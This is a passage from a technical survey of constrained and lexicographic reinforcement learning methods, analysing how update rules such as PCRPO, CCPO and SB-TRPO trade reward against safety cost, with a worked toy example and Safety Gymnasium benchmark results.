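where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and the maximum runs only over actions that the higher-ranked objectives still allow.

This rule avoids the main difficulty in the two-step example. A policy gradient evaluates entering by what the current policy does in the room, which gives an expected cost of 0.8. Q-learning evaluates it by the best action available there, which has zero cost. Entering and staying out therefore tie on safety, so the rule selects entering for its higher reward, and the probability of entering doesn't have to fall first.

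Skalse and colleagues prove that this family converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems with bounded rewards. Either the discount factors must be below 1 or every policy must eventually end the episode, and the learning rates must shrink neither too quickly nor too slowly. Unlike the convergence theorem for SB-TRPO, this theorem covers learning from samples, but it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

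The last condition is that the tolerance $\tau$ must be positive and smaller than the gap between the true values of any two actions in the same state. Read literally, this excludes ties, because a tie is a gap of zero. But the lower-ranked objectives only matter when actions tie on the higher-ranked ones, so the argument seems to need only that $\tau$ be smaller than every nonzero gap. In the two-step example, the smallest such gap in cost is 1, between the safe and the unsafe action. If accidents happen once in a million safe visits, the smallest gap is one in a million, so an agent with $\tau = 0.01$ ignores the accidents and enters.

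Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer generally can't know the right tolerance $\tau$ in advance. For two objectives, they prove that the final shortfall in each is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ for any $\tau$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can thus add up to one collision. But if $\tau$ shrinks during training faster than the estimation errors do, noise breaks the ties between actions, and the agent may permanently discard one that is safe and rewarding.

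### Priorities through learning rates

Their other family of methods uses policy gradients. It first optimises the policy for the highest-ranked objective, then maximises the next one while keeping the first within $\tau$ of the value it reached. The tolerance ensures that Slater's condition holds, and a multiplier enforces the constraint. Skalse and colleagues run these stages simultaneously on separate timescales, rather than in sequence. Value estimates are updated fastest, followed by the policy's response to cost, then the multiplier, then the policy's response to reward.

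If $u_t$ is the learning rate for cost and $w_t$ the much smaller one for reward, the combined update is

$$w_t\, g_r - (u_t + \lambda w_t)\, g_c.$$

The effective weight on cost is $\lambda + u_t/w_t$, which grows without limit because the theory requires $w_t/u_t$ to go to zero. With $u_t = t^{-0.6}$ and $w_t = t^{-0.9}$, for example, $u_t/w_t$ exceeds 10/3 after about 55 updates. With a weight above 10/3, plain gradient steps from the starting point of the two-step example ended with an agent that never enters. Whether the growing weight does harm depends on how much the agent has learned before the weight gets that high.

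According to the theorem for this family, if the underlying single-objective algorithm finds a local or global optimum to within some error, so does the lexicographic version. One step of the proof is doubtful for global optima, because it assumes that a weighted sum of objectives has no misleading stationary points if each objective alone has none. In the two-step example, neither the reward $p$ nor the cost $pq$ has such a point, but the weighted sum $p - 10pq$ has one at $p = 0$ and $q = 0.59$. The local version is less affected, because the policy at that point is a local lexicographic optimum.

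Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that such constrained optimisation still trades off the objectives. Their method learns the highest-ranked task first. In each state, it then forbids every action whose value for that task is more than a set amount below the best. Lower-ranked tasks can choose only among the permitted actions, however large the reward for a forbidden one. The method rewards randomness during learning to keep as many near-optimal actions as possible. Its convergence theorem assumes finitely many permitted actions, and the method approximates the theoretical update for robots with continuous controls. *LexiSafe* (2026) applies a lexicographic order of safety and reward to learning from recorded data.

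### Safety experiments with a strict order

Skalse and colleagues tested three of their lexicographic algorithms on small simulated tasks. LDQN learns values with a neural network, while LA2C and LPPO are policy-gradient methods. The researchers compared all three with reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO) and two other constrained methods, running each algorithm ten times on each task. The comparison is only approximate because the constrained methods allowed cost up to a positive limit, while the lexicographic ones minimised it.

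In the first task, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. LA2C and LPPO had the lowest costs but earned little reward, although the task allows a policy that earns a high reward and never leaves the region. LDQN earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignore safety, but its cart sometimes left the region. None of the three consistently reached the policy it was meant to find.

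The second task was a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent in 10% of steps. The results were the reverse of those in the first task. LDQN was the safest method, but it mostly stayed near the start and earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were about as safe as RCPO and earned the most reward. A guarantee about the limit of training is evidently a poor guide to which algorithm will do well in a run of practical length.

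In the third task, a car had to cross a busy junction, with a reward of 10 for arriving and a cost of 1 per collision. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as a random agent, but its reward still rose. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agents improve on the lower-ranked objective when the higher-ranked one is too hard to learn. This is worrying for a safety application, because a car that arrives more often while colliding as much as before may look better on a reward curve, and the designer can't tell from a strict order of priorities that the agent has made no progress on the first objective.

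## What can be done when the reward and cost gradients conflict?

An SB-TRPO update may lower reward to achieve its required share of the cost reduction. Another family of methods searches for steps that improve both reward and cost. Whether such a step exists depends on the angle between the reward gradient $g_r$ and the direction that lowers cost fastest, $g_s = -g_c$. The two conflict when this angle is more than 90 degrees ($\langle g_r, g_s\rangle < 0$). A step straight up the reward gradient then raises cost, and a step straight down the cost gradient lowers reward.

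At the start of the two-step example, the plain gradients are $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-0.8, -0.5)$. The cosine of the angle between them is $-0.8/\sqrt{0.89} \approx -0.85$, so the angle is about 148 degrees. The gradients conflict strongly, but some steps still improve both objectives. To first order, such steps exist unless the angle is 180 degrees or one of the gradients is zero.

### Projecting each direction off the other

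Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a technique from multi-task learning to find such a step. When the two directions conflict, their method, PCRPO, removes from each one the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{\langle g_r, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s, \qquad g_s^+ = g_s - \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

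The vector $g_r^+$ is perpendicular to $g_s$, so it raises reward without changing cost to first order. Likewise, $g_s^+$ lowers cost without changing reward. PCRPO updates the policy along the average of these two vectors. If the angle between $g_r$ and $g_s$ is 90 degrees or less, it averages $g_r$ and $g_s$ themselves.

In the example, $g_r^+ = (0.28, -0.45)$ and $g_s^+ = (0, -0.5)$. The table compares their average with other directions at the same point.

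| Direction | Change in $p$ (and reward) | Change in $q$ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gradient | +1 | 0 | +0.80 |
| Cost-lowering direction | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.89 |
| Plain average | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Average after projecting $g_s$ only | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.28 |
| Average after projecting both | +0.14 | −0.47 | −0.13 |

The plain average works here, but it stops working as the agent enters less often. At $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.8$ it raises cost, while the projected average still improves both reward and cost. Projecting only $g_s$ fails even at the starting point. Gu and colleagues tested this one-sided version on a simulated humanoid learning to stand up, and it did worse than the two-sided version on both reward and cost.

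With very small steps, the projected average in the two-step example always raises $p$ and lowers $q$ while both are strictly between 0 and 1. The agent enters every time by the time $q$ has fallen to about 0.03. $q$ then falls to zero, and training reaches the best zero-cost policy without ever giving up reward.

PCRPO uses natural gradients in practice, and the argument can fail for them if they are projected with the ordinary inner product. At $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.5$, the averaged direction is then about $(0.044, -0.133)$. The predicted change in cost is $0.5 \times 0.044 - 0.1 \times 0.133$, which is positive, so the update would raise cost even though the projection was meant to resolve the conflict. Projecting with the Fisher inner product avoids this error.

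### The slack band in PCRPO

PCRPO builds on CRPO, which switches abruptly between reward steps and cost steps at the limit. To soften the switch, Gu and colleagues place a band around the cost limit $d$, with an upper slack $h^+ \ge 0$ and a lower slack $h^- \le 0$. The policy's estimated cost then selects one of three modes:

- Above $d + h^+$, the update only lowers cost.
- Between $d + h^-$ and $d + h^+$, it combines the two directions as described above.
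- Below $d + h^-$, it only raises reward.

In a test on a walking robot, the slacks were set to 20 and −20. When both shrank to zero during training, the cost converged to the limit and the reward stayed high.

At $d = 0$ the third mode never occurs, because no policy has a negative cost. If $h^+$ is also zero, every update is a cost-only step until the cost is zero, and plain gradient descent ends with the agent staying out of the room. A small positive slack prevents this. With $h^+ = 0.01$, cost-only steps lower $p$ to about 0.016 and leave $q$ at 0.62. The combined steps then lower $q$ and raise $p$ until the agent always enters and acts safely. But this recovery relies on exact gradients when the agent visits the room in fewer than 2% of episodes.

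The theorem for PCRPO concerns the sum of the two objectives, $J_r - J_c$. Gu and colleagues assume that the gradient of this sum changes at a rate of at most $L$ and that the step size is at most $1/L$. Under these assumptions, a combined update with equal weights increases the sum if the angle between the two objectives' gradients is below 180 degrees. Cost can still rise, provided that reward rises more. Projection prevents cost from rising if the step is short enough, but the theorem doesn't specify how short. Gu and colleagues also claim convergence to optimal performance, although their proof shows only that the sum increases at each such update.

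### The safest car never moves

At $p = 0$ and $q = 0.8$, the reward gradient $(1, 0)$ and the cost-lowering direction $(-0.8, 0)$ are exactly 180 degrees apart, so both projections are zero and the combined update stops. The agent earns no reward, and neither gradient has a component that would lower $q$.

Such a point is called Pareto stationary because no direction improves one objective to first order without harming the other. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better on one objective and at least as good on the other, and locally Pareto optimal if this holds among nearby policies. The agent that never enters is locally Pareto optimal but not Pareto optimal, because the best zero-cost policy is just as safe and earns more.

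Zhou, Huang and colleagues illustrate the same problem in *Gradient-Adaptive Pareto Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a self-driving car that is perfectly safe because it never moves and, at the other extreme, a record-breaking racing car that crashes. A method that only accepts updates that improve both objectives can't leave either policy.

Zhou and colleagues also object to how older Pareto methods weight the gradients. These methods use the shortest vector among all weighted averages of $g_r$ and $g_s$. When both weights are positive, the resulting update raises reward and lowers cost by the same amount to first order, whatever their units. At the start of the two-step example, the update is $(0.07, -0.26)$, which raises reward and lowers cost by 0.07 each.

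Their method, GCPO, makes two changes. It first divides each gradient by its squared length, which makes the two improvements proportional to the squared lengths of the original gradients. This is meant to favour the objective that is further from its optimum, assuming that objective has the longer gradient. The assumption can fail. For example, if a logistic function computes $p$, the reward gradient is $p(1-p)$, which is tiny near $p = 0$, where the reward is furthest from its best value.

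The second change caps the weight on reward. GCPO tightens the cap when cost isn't falling fast enough and loosens it when reward has stopped improving. This lets the racing car give up speed to stop crashing, but it doesn't help the parked car, because a cap can only move weight from reward to cost. The parked car already meets the paper's definition of success, a locally Pareto-optimal policy that satisfies the constraint.

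### A safety signal that looks ahead

A projected update is only as good as the cost gradient used to compute it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore changes the safety signal as well as the update. Its method, Cone-Constrained Policy Optimization (CCPO), replaces expected cost with a constraint aggregation function.

Suppose there are $m$ constraints, and let $v_i(s)$ be the amount by which state $s$ breaks constraint $i$, or zero if it doesn't. CCPO combines these amounts into one number and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

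$$H(s) = \frac{1}{b}\log\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^m e^{b\,v_i(s)}}{m+1}, \qquad z(s) = 1 - e^{-kH(s)}.$$

A large $b$ makes $H$ close to the worst single violation, and $k$ controls how quickly the score $z$ approaches 1. A safe state scores exactly zero. With one constraint, $b = 10$, and $k = 1$, a violation of size 1 scores 0.61 and a violation of size 2 scores 0.85.

The constraint aggregation function adds up these scores along the trajectory:

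$$F^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t w_t\, z(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad w_0 = 1, \quad w_{t+1} = w_t\,(1 - z(s_t)).$$

The weight $w_t$ behaves like a chance of survival. If $z(s)$ were the probability that the episode ends in state $s$, $w_t$ would be the probability of still being in the episode at step $t$. The total therefore never exceeds 1. Separating the first step from the rest gives the recursion

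$$F^\pi(s) = z(s) + \gamma\,\big(1 - z(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[F^\pi(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Applying the right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. The recursion thus has only one bounded solution, and repeated application converges to it. CCPO trains a network to satisfy this equation on recorded transitions.

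Hao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system with a deterministic policy, $F^\pi(s) = 0$ exactly when $s$ is in the policy's feasible set. If the trajectory never breaks a constraint, every score is zero and so is the sum. If it first breaks a constraint at step $t$, all earlier scores were zero, so $w_t$ is still 1 and this step adds $\gamma^t z(s_t) > 0$. No other term is negative, so the sum is positive. An agent following $\pi$ also never leaves the set of states where $F^\pi$ is zero if it starts there. With a random policy, $F^\pi(s) = 0$ means that the agent stays safe forever with probability one.

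The implementation smooths the violation measure to make it differentiable, which gives safe states a small positive score. It then treats a state as feasible if its score is below a small threshold, instead of requiring a score of exactly zero.

The function $F^\pi$ is positive even before a violation occurs. For example, if a car is certain to crash in $N$ steps and any violation scores 1, then $F^\pi = \gamma^N$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.37 a hundred steps before the crash and 0.90 ten steps before. An ordinary estimate of future discounted cost rises in the same way if the crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The main differences are that $F^\pi$ stays bounded, reflects the size of violations and combines several constraints.

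The survival weight also changes the safety ranking of policies that aren't perfectly safe. If each collision scores 0.9, an immediate collision followed by safe driving gives a total of 0.9, while colliding at every step gives only about 0.999 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal is better at helping an agent avoid a violation than at helping it recover from one. Under a hard constraint, this distortion doesn't alter the target, because the policies with zero expected cost are the same as those with $F^\pi = 0$ from every start state. In the two-step example, where an episode contains at most one violation, the average of $F^\pi$ over start states is a constant times $pq$, so the angle between the reward and cost gradients is the same as before.

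### The cone and the step size

CCPO defines its risk as the average of $F^\pi$ over start states. From here on, $g_s$ is the direction that lowers this risk fastest. After projecting the two directions as PCRPO does, CCPO considers every combination

$$g = \alpha\, g_r^+ + \beta\, g_s^+, \qquad \alpha, \beta > 0.$$

These combinations form a cone. Because each projected vector is perpendicular to the opposing original direction, the two improvements separate. If $\psi$ is the angle between $g_r$ and $g_s$,

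$$\langle g, g_r\rangle = \alpha\,\|g_r\|^2\sin^2\psi, \qquad \langle g, g_s\rangle = \beta\,\|g_s\|^2\sin^2\psi.$$

Both are positive, so every direction in the cone improves both objectives to first order. A fixed weighted average of the unprojected directions may not. At the start of the two-step example, it improves both only if the weight on reward is between 0.44 and 0.53. At $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.8$, this interval is only 0.00004 wide.

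CCPO weights each projected vector by the length of the other original gradient and divides both weights by the sum of the two lengths:

$$\alpha = \frac{\|g_s\|}{\|g_r\|+\|g_s\|}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_r\|+\|g_s\|}.$$

The two parts of the step then have equal length. In the two-step example, with $pq$ as the risk, CCPO's direction is $(0.14, -0.48)$, almost the same as PCRPO's. If a designer counts each violation as 10, CCPO's direction doesn't change, but PCRPO's becomes $(0.14, -2.72)$, which almost entirely lowers $q$.

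These weights also lead to a simple step-size condition. Let $L_r$ and $L_s$ bound how fast the gradients of reward and risk change. Hao and colleagues prove that under conflict, as long as the angle is below 180 degrees, every step size

$$0 < \eta < \min\left\{\frac{1}{2L_r},\; \frac{1}{2L_s}\right\}$$

raises reward and lowers risk in the same update. The predicted gains are proportional to $\eta\sin^2\psi$, and the bound on the error from curvature is proportional to $\eta^2\sin^2\psi$. The angle cancels when the proof compares them, and the weights keep the ratio of gradient lengths from tightening the condition. PCRPO's theorem, by contrast, guarantees an increase only in the sum.

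The angle still determines how much each update achieves. The factor $\sin^2\psi$ is 0.28 at the start of the example but only 0.00016 at $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.8$. The projected vectors nearly vanish when the angle is close to 180 degrees, so CCPO switches to a step that only lowers risk when $\sin\psi$ is below a set threshold. This fallback can cause the lock-in described earlier for recovery steps. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and training starts from $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.8$, where $\sin\psi$ is 0.06. The fallback lowers $p$, which moves the angle even closer to 180 degrees. Training then ends at $p = 0$ with $q$ still about 0.8. With a threshold of 0.01, the cone update would have raised $p$ instead.

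### How far the finite-step result goes

Hao and colleagues also bound how many updates CCPO needs. The bound assumes exact gradients, bounded rewards, and smooth objectives on a closed and bounded set of parameters. It also assumes a form of gradient domination, in which the length of the risk gradient is at least a constant times the gap between the current risk and the lowest risk in the set.

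Let $\delta_k$ be that gap after $k$ updates. Until the gap is small, each update reduces it by at least a constant times $\delta_k^2$, so $1/\delta_k$ grows at least linearly. The risk therefore comes within a chosen tolerance of its minimum after finitely many updates. Later updates may raise the risk slightly, but it stays within that tolerance of the minimum.

In the second part of the proof, each update increases a weighted combination of reward and risk by at least a fixed amount until the policy is nearly Pareto stationary. The combination is bounded, so the policy must eventually reach that point. If both tolerances equal a small $\varepsilon$ and CCPO's thresholds are as large as the theorem allows, the bound on the total number of updates grows like $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64.

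The end point that the theorem guarantees is a policy with nearly the least risk at which

$$\min_{\mu \ge 0}\,\|g_r + \mu\, g_s\|$$

is also close to zero. The agent that never enters the room satisfies this exactly. At $p = 0$ and $q = 0.8$, choosing $\mu = 1.25$ gives $(1,0) + 1.25\,(-0.8, 0) = (0,0)$, and the risk is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish the parked car from the best safe driver.

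Gradient domination is also hard to guarantee together with zero risk. For finite problems with softmax policies, Hao and colleagues justify it by restricting the scores to a bounded set. Every action then has a positive minimum probability, including any unsafe action in a state that the agent visits, so even the safest policy allowed may have some risk.

### Braking and navigation

In the first experiment, a car approaches a fixed obstacle and can only brake or coast. The task cost penalises speed and hard or uneven braking, and the constraint is that the car mustn't reach the obstacle. The true boundary of the feasible set is easy to calculate by simulating full braking from each combination of distance and speed. The learned function reproduced this boundary closely, except in regions that the agent had rarely explored.

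After 1,600 updates, the policy trained by CCPO was safe when started from any of the 15 test states, and its average task cost was 1.05% above the optimum. CPO's policy was also safe from all 15, but its average task cost was 39.44% above the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods failed from at least one test state. This problem has two state variables and a known answer, so it is a good check that the function represents the right set, but it gives little evidence about large networks.

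Hao and colleagues then trained simulated robots on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with five runs per method. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a violation, followed by the return, both averaged over the last 10% of training. Feasible region iteration (FRI) is an earlier method that learns the feasible set from a yes-or-no violation signal.

| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
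|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | 4.91%, 23.7 | 0.48%, 28.6 | 0.30%, 25.1 | 4.49%, 13.9 |
| PCRPO | 42.79%, 22.0 | 11.88%, 24.9 | 16.82%, 8.8 | 6.62%, 15.2 |
| CPO | 50.17%, 22.4 | 46.89%, 12.7 | 4.79%, 25.7 | 26.12%, 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.50%, 19.3 | 48.47%, 25.8 | 3.29%, 21.9 | 17.63%, 3.3 |
| FRI | 4.78%, 18.1 | 6.56%, 30.7 | 8.29%, 10.1 | 83.55%, 25.9 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and was close to the lowest on PointGoal. Its return was well below the best only on RacecarGoal, where the best return came from a method that violated a constraint in most episodes. These differences are large, but CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are designed to keep an average cost under a limit, while CCPO is designed to keep lowering risk. The comparison with PCRPO is more informative, although CCPO differs from it in both the safety signal and the update rule, so the results don't show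 which change mattered more.

Even CCPO's best result, on DoggoGoal, is about three violations in a thousand episodes. On PointGoal it is about one in twenty.

### Directions near the cost limit

Two other methods build their direction from the current distance to the cost limit. The boundary-seeking policy gradient of Fan and colleagues follows from their result that an optimal feasible policy often uses its whole cost allowance. Its step has two parts:

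$$g_r^+ \;-\; \eta\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\,\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|}.$$

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The first part is the projected reward gradient, which leaves the cost unchanged to first order whatever the angle between the reward and cost gradients. The second part moves the cost towards the limit from either side, so it raises the cost when the policy is below the limit.

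Fan and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, the expected cost converges to the limit $d$. If the policy parameters also converge, no small change to them along the boundary improves reward to first order. On a Safety Gymnasium navigation task, the method earned more reward than CRPO and another gradient method, whose costs both stayed well below the limit.

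Pulling the cost up to the limit can do harm when the cost counts accidents. Suppose the limit in the two-step example is 0.1 and the agent has already reached $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, where reward is at its maximum and cost is zero. The pull raises $q$ to 0.1, so the agent acts unsafely in a tenth of its visits without gaining any reward. The result about using the whole allowance doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit.

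At $d = 0$ the pull can only lower cost, as desired, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. The theorem assumes that the length of the cost gradient stays above some positive constant. A zero-cost policy has the lowest possible cost, so the cost gradient there is zero if the parameters can vary freely.

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues that scales its correction by the steepness of the cost surface, keeps a learned multiplier $\lambda$ and adds a term that is active only above the limit. Its direction is $g_r - \lambda_{\text{eff}}\, g_c$ with

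$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, J_c(\pi) - d)}{\|g_c\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. Since the extra term vanishes once the policy is feasible, the modified problem has the same solutions to the first-order optimality conditions as the original one.

The extra term doesn't always resolve a conflict. Belouadah and colleagues' guarantee that cost will decrease applies only when the violation exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$. At the start of the two-step example, with $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the effective multiplier is $0.4/0.89 = 0.45$ and the direction is $(0.64, -0.22)$, which raises cost. The learned multiplier has to grow to about 0.45 before the combined step lowers cost.

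In experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO had the highest return on all four navigation tasks among the methods that met a cost limit of 25, with average costs between 23.4 and 24.4. The main convergence analysis assumes a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, so it doesn't cover a limit of zero. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that the scaling depends on accurate cost gradients.

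### Joint improvement can stop short of safety

If every update must both raise reward and lower cost, training can stop while the cost is still high. Suppose an agent's only decision is whether to take a rewarding but unsafe shortcut, which it does with probability $q$, and that reward and cost both equal $q$. The safest policy is $q = 0$, but the directions that raise reward and lower cost are opposed everywhere, so no step improves both and every policy is Pareto optimal. A rule that accepts only joint improvements therefore stays at its starting point, even if that is $q = 0.8$.

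The methods in this section avoid that outcome by no longer trying to improve reward and cost together. PCRPO takes steps that only reduce cost until the cost is inside its band. At $d = 0$ with a slack of 0.01, it stops taking these steps when the agent takes the shortcut in 1% of episodes. GCPO caps the weight on reward, and CCPO's fallback lowers $q$ to zero.

Sacrificing reward is the right choice in the shortcut problem, because no safe policy earns any. In the two-step example, the agent could learn to act safely inside the room and earn the full reward, but the same fallback keeps it out. The gradients don't distinguish the two cases, because the reward gradient and the cost-lowering direction are 180 degrees apart both at $p = 0$ in the two-step example and everywhere in the shortcut problem.

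## How close to zero cost do these rules come in experiments?

The examples so far have had only a few decisions and exact gradients. In a simulated robot task, an episode can last a thousand steps, and the agent has only noisy estimates of how each action affects reward and cost. Most published tests of these update rules use Safety Gymnasium, a collection of such tasks, with a cost limit well above zero.

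### The benchmark

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium* with more tasks and robots, and also wrote SafePO, a library of constrained learning methods. In the navigation tasks, a robot uses lidar, a laser distance sensor, to reach a goal, push a box to a target or drive in circles inside a boundary. It incurs a cost when it touches a hazard or leaves the permitted area. In the velocity tasks, a robot learns to run or swim and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

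The Goal tasks also reward small progress. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes episodes of 1,000 steps in which the robot gains reward by moving towards the goal and loses it by moving away. A robot that drives away from the goal therefore ends with a negative total.

Researchers use the benchmark largely because others do, which makes results comparable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also gives its standard metrics and varied tasks as reasons for using it. The benchmark has limits as a test of safety, however. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) object in *HASARD* that its camera-based tasks all reduce to movement in two dimensions, with hazards that stand still or follow fixed paths.

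A bigger problem for this question is that the benchmark assumes a cost budget, usually 25 (*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

### Ten methods with the limit set to zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods from SafePO, all with the cost limit set to 0. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and CPPO-PID use multipliers, which CPPO-PID adjusts with PID control. CPO, C-TRPO and FOCOPS (a relative of CPO that needs less computation) rely on trust regions. PCPO and CUP project each update back towards the feasible policies, and P3O adds a penalty for exceeding the limit.

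The experiments used five navigation tasks at the highest difficulty level, which has the most hazards, and two velocity tasks. Each method trained for 20 million steps on each task, with five random seeds. SB-TRPO used a safety bias of $\beta = 0.75$ throughout.

Average cost doesn't show how often an agent is perfectly safe, so Wagner and colleagues added two measures. If episode $i$ has total reward $R_i$ and total cost $C_i$, then over $N$ episodes

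$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ is 1 if the episode contains no violation and 0 otherwise. Safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation. Safe reward is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

When an agent's reward is negative, a violation improves its safe reward by replacing a negative number with zero. On Point Goal, for example, CPO's average reward was $-1.5$, but its safe reward was $-1.3$.

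The measurements come from the last 50 training episodes, when the policy still chooses its actions partly at random. Observing 50 episodes without a violation only rules out violation rates above about 6%. The reported values are also rounded. SB-TRPO had a reported safety probability of 1.0 on Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot hops forward, but its average cost was 0.00028, so at least one episode contained a violation.

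### An easy task and a hard one

In Car Circle, a small car earns reward by driving fast around a circle without crossing a boundary. In Point Goal, a simpler robot has to reach a goal among many hazards. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five runs for five of the methods.

| Method | Car Circle: safety probability | Car Circle: safe reward | Point Goal: safety probability | Point Goal: safe reward |
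|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 7.5 ± 1.5 | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 1.6 ± 0.5 |
| CPO | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.76 | 0.86 ± 0.05 | −1.3 ± 0.4 |
| C-TRPO | 0.97 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.5 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | −2.2 ± 1.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 ± 0.26 | 11 ± 4 | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.09 ± 0.29 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.86 ± 0.17 | 7.5 ± 2.4 | 0.47 ± 0.13 | 1.3 ± 1.1 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times as much reward. As we would expect from the two-step example, CPO was safe but stuck at a low reward. Videos of the trained policies show CPO's and C-TRPO's cars moving back and forth near the centre, where they rarely reach the boundary and earn little reward.

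On Point Goal, the methods that put cost first were clearly safer than SB-TRPO, but they earned negative reward. The same happened on the other three hard navigation tasks (Car Goal, Point Push and Car Push), where the safest method on each had a negative safe reward. On Car Goal, the videos show robots trained with CPO and C-TRPO staying away from the area with the goals and hazards, much as the agent in the two-step example learns to stay out of the room.

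On the hard tasks, even the safest policies had violations in 7% to 16% of episodes. The highest safety probabilities were 0.84 on Point Push, 0.93 on Car Push, 0.88 on Point Goal and 0.89 on Car Goal. Yet on Point Goal, a robot that starts clear of the hazards and never moves would have no violations and earn about zero reward, which is more than CPO or C-TRPO earned. The remaining violations therefore don't show that the task can't be done safely.

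The violations also went on for some time. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, and about 32% of its episodes contained a violation, so the average cost of those episodes was about 56. CPO violated the constraint less than half as often, but its average cost of 9.3 corresponds to about 66 per unsafe episode. Both averages are below the usual limit of 25, so both policies would have passed a standard test, even though SB-TRPO's was unsafe in almost a third of its episodes.

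SB-TRPO was not the best method on every task. On Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian was safer and its reward was still slightly above zero, so a cautious designer might prefer it. On Hopper Velocity, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, with a safe reward of 880 ± 182 against 860 ± 378 and no recorded violations. On Swimmer Velocity, P3O had a higher average reward than SB-TRPO (110 ± 58 against 49 ± 27) and a lower average cost (0.22 ± 0.16 against 0.87 ± 3.24), but SB-TRPO had more episodes without a violation.

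CPO's success on Hopper shows that a limit of zero doesn't always lead to a low reward, although C-TRPO earned a reward of only 4.2 on the same task. One possible reason for the difference is that CPO takes a reward step after a batch without violations, whereas C-TRPO's barrier allows only recovery steps when the limit is zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because CPO also had few violations on Car Circle and still earned little reward there.

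### The direction of the updates

To find out why SB-TRPO earned more, Wagner and colleagues measured the angles between each method's updates and the two gradients on Car Circle. CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were mostly at about 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, which suggests that both methods spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to it.

SB-TRPO's updates followed the direction of falling cost less closely than those of the other two methods, but stayed well within 75 degrees of it. SB-TRPO therefore made progress on both objectives, at least according to the estimated gradients.

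Wagner and colleagues say these angles support their theorem that SB-TRPO improves reward when the gradients are well aligned. The evidence is indirect because the theorem's condition concerns only the cost step, but they measured the angles using the combined update.

They also compared the predicted effect of each update with its effect on the surrogate objectives (the estimates that trust-region methods optimise). The predictions were accurate for cost but too low for reward. The predictions and the surrogate values used the same samples, so the comparison tests the linear and quadratic approximations but not the effect of sampling noise.

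### What happens at a limit of 15

Part of SB-TRPO's advantage could come from giving the other methods a limit they weren't designed for. Wagner and colleagues therefore reran four of these methods on four tasks with a limit of 15. The table gives safety probability, followed by safe reward, for two of the tasks.

| Method | Point Goal, limit 0 | Point Goal, limit 15 | Swimmer, limit 0 | Swimmer, limit 15 |
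|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.86, −1.3 | 0.69, 0.29 | 0.99, −3.8 | 0.001, 0.001 |
| C-TRPO | 0.88, −2.2 | 0.66, 1.2 | 0.97, −18 | 0.009, 0.05 |
| RCPO | 0.85, −0.01 | 0.71, 1.0 | 0.67, 7.0 | 0, 0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.79, 0.09 | 0.82, −0.18 | 0.33, 1.3 | 0, 0 |

With the higher limit, C-TRPO and RCPO came close to SB-TRPO's 0.68 and 1.6 on Point Goal, and the remaining differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Much of SB-TRPO's lead on this task therefore depends on holding the other methods to a limit of zero.

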